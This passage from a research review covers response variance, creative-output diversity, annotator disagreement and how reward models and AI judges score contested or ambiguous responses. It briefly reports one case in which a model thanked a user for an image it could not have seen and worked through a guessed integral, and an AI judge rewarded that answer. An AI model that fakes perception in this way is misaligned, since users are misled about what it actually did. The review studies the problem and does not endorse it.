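Some of the added instructions increased the differences between models. Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet improved originality, but the variance between models was 0.112, compared with 0.037 for the plain request. Banning titles and colons lowered the share of ideas that appeared only once, a measure of diversity in wording, by 5.9 percentage points, but it did not lower originality scores.

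The formatting around a prompt can have a similar effect on wording. *The Price of Format* (2025) compares minimal prompts with the full chat template, the fixed structure that normally surrounds a user's message. With the same training data, the full template produced less diverse text in every model tested. The variation in a model's responses therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, whatever the user writes.

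### Hard tasks can look the same

Scores also vary when the task is clear but the model sometimes fails. Suppose a user writes "find the bug" about code with a hard bug. The model finds it 20% of the time, narrows down its location 30% of the time and misses it 50% of the time. If these outcomes have mean scores of 8, 6 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 3.44. The scores have exactly the same distribution as they did for the bare code, so nobody could distinguish the two prompts from the scores alone. Stating the task reduces the bare code's variance to 1 but can't reduce the variance for the hard bug, because that prompt already states the task.

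Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the effect of instructions from the effect of chance. They varied the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message, and marked each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. With *N* system prompts and *M* answers for each, the expected variance of the average marks is:

$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N M}\;\mathrm{mean}_n\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big]}_{\text{from chance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_n(p_n)}_{\text{from system prompts}}$$

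Here *p<sub>n</sub>* is the true success rate under system prompt *n*, and the mean and variance are taken over all *N* system prompts. The researchers used 16 system prompts and sampled 128 answers for each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. On questions from the training set for IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys strict rules about the form of its answer, most of the variance came from the system prompts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, most of it came from chance differences among the answers. AIME questions are hard but clear, so one would expect this pattern if the model understood the task but sometimes failed at it.

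The IFBench result is less informative about unclear prompts because its questions also state what the user wants, and a better system prompt probably helps by making the model follow the rules more carefully. Variance between instructions can therefore be large even when the user's request has only one reading.

The formula also divides the chance variation by *M*. Suppose half the system prompts give a success rate of 40% and the other half 60%. The variance among system prompts is then 0.01. Chance adds 0.24 to the variance of a single answer but only about 0.002 to the variance of an average of 128 answers. The system prompts therefore explain most of the variance in the averages but only 4% of the variance in single answers. Best-vs-worst pairing compares single answers, so chance affects it much more than it affects Gao and colleagues' measurements.

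Their results also show that high variance can make a question useful for finding a better system prompt. When they searched using all 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, accuracy on the 2025 competition barely changed. Using only two questions whose scores varied widely between system prompts raised it from 47.03% to 54.01%. They subtracted chance variation before choosing questions, since raw variance would have favoured those the model gets right about half the time.

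Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, come closest to testing for unclear prompts directly. One language model writes several clarifications of a question, and another answers each clarified version. The researchers measure spread by entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they diverge. Entropy splits in much the same way as variance:

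$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]$$

*X* is the question, *C* the clarification and *Y* the answer. The term *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and the last term measures the uncertainty that remains after it. A question the model simply can't answer should have a high value only for the last term.

The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5 on a set of instructions with deliberately obvious ambiguities and on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions whose ambiguities are often subtle. The part due to clarification averaged 0.75 for ambiguous instructions and 0.10 for clear ones, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous search questions and 0.28 for clear ones. It fell sharply when the researchers repeated the measurement on the clarified versions.

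They then tested how well each measure picked out the ambiguous prompts. The figures below give the chance that a measure ranks a random ambiguous prompt above a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Obvious ambiguities | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of ordinary answers | 66.0% | 54.9% |
| Part due to clarifications written by a model | 81.3% | 71.7% |
| Part due to the datasets' own clarifications | 96.7% | 89.8% |

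For the search questions, measuring the total spread of the answers worked barely better than guessing. Measuring how the answers changed after clarification worked much better, but it needed clarifications that covered what the user might have meant.

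## Open-ended creative requests with many good answers

A request for a metaphor about time makes the task clear, unlike an obscure prompt such as code with no instructions. Readers may still disagree about which metaphor is best, because that depends on taste.

When people assume that open-ended prompts produce widely varying responses, they often could mean that the texts, their scores or readers' opinions vary. Any of these can vary without the others. Suppose a model writes two similar metaphors that compare time to a river. Half the readers rate the first 5 out of 5 and the second 2, and the other half do the reverse. Textual diversity is low because the metaphors are so similar, and the response variance is zero because both average 3.5. Yet every reader strongly prefers one metaphor, and readers are evenly split on which.

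### Open-ended requests in WildChat

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended requests. They began with 37,426 single-turn WildChat queries to GPT-4 that were in English, non-toxic and between 15 and 200 characters long. They then used GPT-4o to classify each query by whether it sought meaningful information, whether it was a greeting or a question about the model, and whether it allowed one good answer or several. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones.

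GPT-4o labelled 58.0% of the open-ended queries as creative content generation, 23.6% as requests to explain a concept and 15.2% as brainstorming. A query could have several labels. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 74.7% of the time.

The researchers also asked people whether 100 of the queries were really open-ended, with three people judging each one. A majority said yes for 89. When asked how many reasonable answers a query allowed, people chose "more than 20" in 34.66% of their judgements and "fewer than 3" in 18.73%. Some queries received both answers.

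This selection leaves out most obscure prompts. The length limit excludes nearly all pasted scripts and long blocks of code, and GPT-4o discarded text it found meaningless. It also reworded unclear queries, although it was told to make minimal corrections, such as changing "commun" to "communication". A short fan-fiction premise with no request could have passed all these checks, but the results mostly concern prompts with a clear task.

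### How similar the responses are

For 100 of the queries, Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity between each model's responses to the same query. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses paired at random from the whole collection.

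The researchers then tried min-p decoding, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a much higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Even so, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence. The 50 most similar responses to each query came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

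In a later reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how much these figures show. They object that responses to unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for phone cases, however original they are. They attribute much of the measured similarity to this effect but report that some remains. They also point out that nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have been more varied.

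The two teams disagree about the time metaphors too. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups of responses on their map, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphor in each response and ran several other analyses, all of which contradicted this description. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. They leave open whether the Artificial Hivemind is real.

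Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, measured the variety of answers without using embeddings. An AI judge grouped answers together if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing another. Each of their 1,000 queries asked for one item from a category with many plausible options. They kept a query only if five trial answers were varied enough, which required at least three different answers. The table shows how many different answers each model gave in ten attempts.

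| Model | Average number of different answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.56 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 |

Recent models therefore still often repeat themselves, even on queries chosen for their variety. But these queries ask for a single suggestion, and stories may differ in more ways than suggestions do.

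A direct test of the assumption about open-ended prompts would compare prompts that differ in how open they are. Jiang and colleagues did this roughly, across 42 models. Average response similarity was 0.800 for queries that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. The more open queries got more varied responses, but the difference was small. Textual diversity would therefore be a poor way to detect open-ended prompts, and neither study measured it for obscure ones.

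### Similar responses, divided readers

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements on 50 of the queries. For each query, people rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs. Twenty-five people judged each response and each pair. When comparing a pair, they could say that either response was much better or slightly better, or that the two were similar.

Readers' judgements of a pair were often spread widely across these five options, so readers can disagree about responses even when models tend to write similar ones. But a wide spread doesn't always mean that readers have opposite tastes. If half the readers call the first response much better and the other half slightly better, they all prefer the same response. Readers could also choose almost at random when two responses are nearly identical.

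The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus, each with two sets of criteria) and 56 language models. Each language model's score measured how predictable the response was to that model. The table gives average correlations, where 1 means the scores rank responses exactly as people do and 0 means no relationship.

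| Responses included | Predictability | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 60% with the most similar human ratings, chosen across all queries | 0.242 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| The 60% with the most similar human ratings, chosen within each query | 0.412 | 0.312 | 0.248 |
| The 120 with the most varied ratings | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| The 30 with the most varied ratings | −0.108 | −0.073 | 0.070 |

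Even for the full set, the automatic scores track human ratings only weakly. The reward models differ greatly. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model reached 0.462, while Nvidia's much larger Nemotron model reached only 0.084. On average, a response's predictability under the language models tracked human ratings slightly better than the reward models' scores did, although the language models were not trained to score responses.

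Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when responses are similar in quality or when people disagree. The correlations do fall in most of these subsets, but choosing responses with similar human ratings lowers the correlation even if the scorers' errors are no larger, because it leaves smaller differences to detect. If the spread of human ratings halved and the reward models' errors stayed the same, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.17.

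Much the same applies to the responses with the most varied ratings. Ratings vary most when people divide evenly among the five grades, which makes the average 3, so the most disputed responses will tend to have similar averages. With only 30 responses, chance could also move a correlation by more than 0.3 in either direction. When the researchers measured disagreement by the share of people outside the largest group, the reward models' correlation for the 30 most disputed responses was 0.378, higher than for the full set.

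The pairwise judgements are closer to preference training because both responses answer the same prompt. The researchers correlated the difference between the two responses' automatic scores with the difference in human preference. The correlation for the Tulu 3 reward model fell from 0.404 on all pairs to 0.205 on the 60% that people found most similar, and for GPT-4o's overall rating it fell from 0.239 to 0.179. For another reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, it was only 0.054 on all pairs. With a scorer like this, pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses to a creative prompt could produce a wide reward gap between two responses that people like equally.

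### Preference data for creative writing

Readers agree on many creative comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and any two of them agreed on the better story 76.8% to 84.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.548. One story in each pair came from a model trained with the paper's method and the other from the baseline model, so in some pairs one story may have been clearly better.

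Several other datasets remove close or disputed comparisons before training or testing. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses only samples on which all annotators agreed, with 42,058 in its final training set. It also requires a minimum rating difference between the two responses, because pairs with small differences are more likely to contain annotation errors. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), professional screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories that the researchers had designed to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot.

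The prompts in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) come from online logs, so they are more like the WildChat prompts. Three annotators compared the responses to each prompt and wrote detailed comments, which Gemini 3 Flash then merged, resolving any conflicts. Merging the comments gives a reward model a consistent list of reasons to learn from, but it may hide cases where two annotators wanted different things from the same story.

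The two benchmarks below measure how often automatic scorers choose the response that people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It excludes stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose upvotes differ by less than 25%. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so it keeps only pairs in which the more popular story is also the newer one. It then balances the pairs by length, because the story with more upvotes had been the longer one 65.25% of the time.

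On 2,480 test pairs, the best reward models trained on this kind of data were right 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge without such training, scored 73%, and smaller open models scored between 56% and 60%. Careful selection of training pairs seems to matter, because a small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen less carefully levelled off at a lower accuracy than one trained on the 43,827 selected pairs.

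*Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs of responses in English and Chinese. Creative writing instructors planned the prompts, language models wrote the responses, and trained annotators scored them from 0 to 3. The researchers removed responses with serious errors and pairs whose lengths differed greatly. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least one point. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of these pairs, so the same selection affects its results.

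| Scorer | Accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|
| Four conventional reward models, average | 52.7% |
| Fourteen AI judges, average | 53.9% |
| Best AI judge, English | 68.7% |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning, English | 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% |

The evidence that reasoning helps reward models judge matters of taste is mixed. The paper's summary reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before scoring, but only one of the three reached that figure. On LitBench, training a reward model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%.

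Some of the detailed results on WritingPreferenceBench also look unreliable. Two reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. One model's reported accuracy ranged from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, but most of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so that genre may have had only about 11 pairs.

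Conventional reward models probably did better on LitBench because their training stories came from the same forum. WritingPreferenceBench also removes errors and differences in length, both of which can help a scorer guess the winner. Neither benchmark shows how scorers handle pairs that divide readers evenly, because their selection rules exclude most such pairs.

### Training that keeps several good answers

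Suppose readers like two stories equally. A chat model should ideally be able to write either one, but preference training can make one of them much rarer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, explain this using the formula for the ideal result of training, which applies to DPO as well as to reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

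The probability of a response after training depends on its original probability and on its reward. For two responses, this gives:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the two stories keep their original odds. This is good for a creative request but less useful for a prompt containing only code, because users who wanted a repair would still often get an explanation. If the two stories start out equally likely but one has a reward 0.3 higher, the odds become about 20 to 1 when β is 0.1. A small scoring error can therefore nearly eliminate a story that readers like just as much.

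Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes how developers choose the pair:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses close to the highest score in one group and those close to the lowest score in another. A setting called ρ determines how close they must be, as a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores.
3. Use the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as the chosen one and the most typical response in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.
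4. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

When ρ is 0%, this is the same as pairing the best response with the worst. The researchers tried different measures of how unusual a response is, including its probability under the model and how common its words are among the other responses.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The table shows results after training in which the model kept generating new responses as it learned. Diversity is the number of different answers divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over names, cities and occupations.

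| Model | Diversity | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.07% | 0.141 |
| After ordinary DPO | 8.54% | 0.139 |
| After DivPO, using word frequency | 54.14% | 0.141 |

Diversity was 45.6 percentage points higher with DivPO than with ordinary DPO, or more than six times as high, though the paper describes the improvement as 45.6%. In this task, every valid answer had the same reward, so DivPO could favour unusual answers without choosing lower-scoring ones.

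In the second experiment, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's responses were 74.6% more diverse than those of ordinary DPO, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 responses from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the 16 included "witness". The DivPO model used 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

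The researchers then gave these words to the original Llama model and asked it to write one-paragraph stories. Sixteen stories for one title contained 708 different words on average with the DPO model's suggestions and 814 with DivPO's. The quality score was slightly lower with DivPO's suggestions, at 0.1600 compared with 0.1638. Raising ρ to 50% increased the number of different words to 921 but lowered the score to 0.1528.

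These results show that choosing training pairs differently can preserve variety, at least in short outputs. They are weaker evidence about quality, because the scores come from ArmoRM, the reward model that also selected the training pairs for the story words. The full stories differed because of the suggested words, so the experiment doesn't show that DivPO makes a model's own long stories more varied.

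Another approach changes the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes some of the loss of diversity to the standard penalty, which pushes the model toward a few likely responses. It describes a variant by Slocum and colleagues that lets developers control diversity separately from closeness to the original model.

DivPO could also change what a model learns from an obscure prompt. In the earlier bare-code example, the scores ran from 8.1 for an explanation to 3.0 for asking the user what they wanted. With ρ at 30%, the high-scoring group would contain the explanation, the tidier version and the list of possible faults. If the model rarely listed faults, that list would become the chosen response, and training would make this less common reading more likely. The question to the user would still be rejected, as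 the only response in the low-scoring group.

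## How annotators, reward models and AI judges treat the resulting pairs

If a prompt contains only code, and one response explains the code while the other repairs it, annotators may choose different responses depending on how they read the prompt. However, most training data keeps only one label for each pair.

### How often annotators prefer opposite responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. The prompts in both come mainly from real conversations.

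MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators compared the responses in each. They could call either response slightly or significantly better, or call the pair a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those that its public release leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. Three to five annotators gave each response its own score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

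Annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, counting pairs where annotators chose opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Counting only pairs with a significant preference on each side gives 11% and 15%. MultiPref has more disagreement overall but less of the strong kind, so the rates depend heavily on the definition and on how annotators gave their answers.

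To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues listed the causes they found in 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have several.

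| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The first response spoke as the server and described itself as robust and scalable. The second displayed a database command-line prompt and asked what to do next. The first response would be useless to someone who wanted to practise typing commands.

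The researchers used the label "task underspecification" for cases where the two responses follow different valid readings of the task. Many disagreements in the other categories also come from something the prompt leaves out. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and nothing in the question shows which length the user wanted.

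If the shares in the table hold for each whole dataset, unclear tasks contributed to disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Unclear prompts may be more common than this, since annotators can easily agree when both responses interpret the prompt the same way. The samples are also small. A share of 20% in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 13% to 29%.

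### What a split vote does to the reward

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. If a developer trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on every vote, the average loss for this pair is:

$$L(d) = -0.6\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

Here *d* is A's score minus B's. The slope of the loss is σ(*d*) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6. This gives *d* = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

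Many developers take a majority vote before training the reward model, so a pair that split the annotators but mostly favored A is treated as a certain win for A. The loss is then −log σ(*d*), where *d* is A's score minus B's, and it keeps falling as *d* grows. Only the influence of other pairs, a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops *d* from growing.

| Share preferring A | Best score difference, every vote | Best score difference, majority label |
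|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No majority |
| 60% | 0.41 | No limit |
| 75% | 1.10 | No limit |
| 90% | 2.20 | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Keeping every vote does not make the trained model's answers split the way the annotators did. If 60% of annotators prefer explaining bare code to repairing it, the score difference is 0.41. Under the formula for the ideal result of DPO, with β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of explaining over repairing by 1.5<sup>10</sup>. A model that originally did each equally often would end up explaining the code about 58 times as often as repairing it.

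The score difference also doesn't show why people disagreed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, so strong but opposed preferences can look like near-indifference.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its average reward gap was 1.57 points for pairs on which annotators agreed about the better response, 0.86 for pairs that most of them called ties, 1.22 for diverging pairs, and 1.34 for strongly diverging pairs. The model therefore treated strong disagreement more like a clear preference than like a tie.

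The researchers then checked whether a small reward gap could identify strongly diverging pairs. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | Not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | Not tested |
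| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five scores | Not tested | 0.648 |

Reward models that give each response a single score all did slightly worse than guessing when the gap between the two scores was used to identify pairs that annotators disagreed about. For Nemotron, a pair they disagreed about had a wider gap than a pair they agreed about roughly 60% of the time. A wide gap is therefore poor evidence that people agree about a pair. Training on every label, including the dissenting votes, made little difference because the models still gave each response only one score.

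### Hidden context and the Borda count

An interpretation that isn't stated in the prompt is one kind of hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this term for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. An annotator's identity or mood can also be hidden context.

They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of a response *a* is its average chance of winning against every response in the set:

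$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

𝒜 is the set of responses, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of judgements in which *a* beats *b*. For a response compared with itself, *p*(*a*, *a*) = 1/2.

In an invented example, 60% of the people who paste the bare code most want an explanation, then a repair, then a clarifying question. The other 40% most want a repair, and they prefer a clarifying question to an explanation because the question might still lead to a repair.

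| Response | Against explanation | Against repair | Against question | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Repair | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Question | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The repair gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the question, even though a majority prefers the explanation to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

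If the model never asks a question, only the explanation and the repair remain, with Borda counts of 0.55 and 0.45. The ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. The reward for each reading can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled.

The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all responses. Best-vs-worst pairing breaks the second assumption, so the Borda count only roughly describes the results of training on those pairs. A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once, and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on another.

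Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but could harm poorer students far more. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

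One proposed remedy is to ask each annotator about more than two responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when annotators differ in ways the data doesn't record, comparing two responses is not enough and developers need preferences over three. In the example above, separate pairs show that 60% chose the explanation over the repair and 60% chose it over the question, but not whether these were the same people. Complete rankings of all three responses would show whether they were.

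### Reward models that predict a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how widely people's scores for a response would vary, as well as what they would be on average. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that annotators prefer *a* to *b* is:

$$p(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

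Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal curve. A split vote can now produce a large σ instead of a small difference between the means.

The researchers tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained the reward model without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. When they trained on one half at a time, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the predicted variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half. When they combined the halves, the share fell to 53%, and the model attributed the rest to hidden context. This is good evidence that the method can detect a hidden difference in annotators' criteria, at least when that difference is large and affects the whole dataset.

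Detecting annotator disagreement in individual pairs is harder. On MultiPref, the original method scored only 0.549 at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed, and it chose the response that annotators preferred just 53.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also trained on ties and on the difference between slight and significant preferences, both of which the original method ignored. Their version scored 0.615 and chose the preferred response 66.4% of the time, about as often as an ordinary reward model.

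Their best result, 0.648 on HelpSteer2, came from a classifier that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if annotators are likely to give it both 1s and 5s. It would still rank a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about 35% of the time. This may be good enough to choose pairs for a person to review, but a developer who deleted every flagged pair would lose many that annotators agreed on.

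The mean-and-variance approach also can't determine from comparisons alone how large the disagreement is, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which record whether a response is above a low threshold and above a high one. If 84% of people place a response above −1 and 50% place it above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 2. They report better results than earlier methods on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. However, they took these labels from reward models and AI judges because existing datasets rarely include them, so the predicted spread partly depends on those scorers.

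A normal curve also has only one peak. If half the annotators give the explanation of the bare code a 5 and the other half a 1, a normal curve with the same mean peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this by generating many possible scores for each response, without assuming a shape for their distribution. They compared these scores with repeated human ratings and found that the predicted scores formed more separate peaks as human disagreement grew.

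### When the prompt states the preference

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2024. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from 2026, tests newer ones on a slightly different problem: whether a reward model changes its ranking when the prompt makes clear what the user wants. For each of 1,097 instances, Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models do the following:

1. Write four responses to one prompt, differing in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure.
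2. Write a new version of the prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best of the four.
3. Reword each new prompt in two other ways.

In one instance, a prompt asks for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery", which suits a short, formal response. Another prompt asks for an explanation of the term for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

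Each response is right for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses in the same order every time, so it would choose correctly in exactly 50% of pairs and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

| Reward model | Correct pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 45.28% |
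| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored by its own probabilities | 55.38% | 31.07% |

The best reward models clearly use the stated preference, but even the highest-scoring of the 24 models chose the correct response from four options only 49.27% of the time. A clearer prompt therefore won't always produce a correct label, even if it gives the scorer all the information it needs.

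Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked a random 20% of the instances. Some errors may come from prompts that favour the intended response less strongly than Zhou and Li meant. The test also varies style more than task, so it provides little evidence on whether reward models can tell a request to explain code from a request to fix it.

### AI judges on divided pairs

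Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge the instructions used for Arena-Hard and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

| Human preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The AI judge picked a winner about as often when annotators strongly disagreed as when they agreed, so developers can't tell from its verdict whether a pair is contested.

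The researchers also looked at two sensible ways to answer an underspecified prompt: asking the user what they want, or covering several readings in one response. They took responses from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to underspecified prompts in CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. On average, an AI judge scored clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 and responses covering several readings 8.48.

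This gap doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because users may also prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. The researchers didn't collect human scores for these responses, and the two kinds of response may have come from different prompts. Whether or not the judge is biased, best-vs-worst pairing would tend to make the clarifying question the rejected response, as in the bare-code example.

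Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildBench. They used their classifier to rank its prompts by how divisive the responses were, then read the top 50. Eight involved an underspecified task, and for six of these at least one model had asked for clarification. The clarifying response lost in five of those six. The sample is too small to support a general rate, and it includes only the prompts that the classifier ranked as most divisive.

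Another of the 50 prompts shows how a judge can reward a bad guess. The user linked to an image of an integral and asked for its value by three methods. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the expression. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and worked through an integral. WildBench prompts are text, so Claude had probably never seen the image, but the judge gave its answer 8 out of 10 and GPT-4 Turbo's reply 3.

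Models trained on many labels that penalise clarifying questions may learn not to ask them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which uses 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, reports that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This finding is consistent with such training but doesn't identify the cause.

### Newer judges and contested ratings

The problem persists with more capable judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In the largest set, three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries. The researchers compared each judge's scores with the median human score, and each person's scores with those of the other two.

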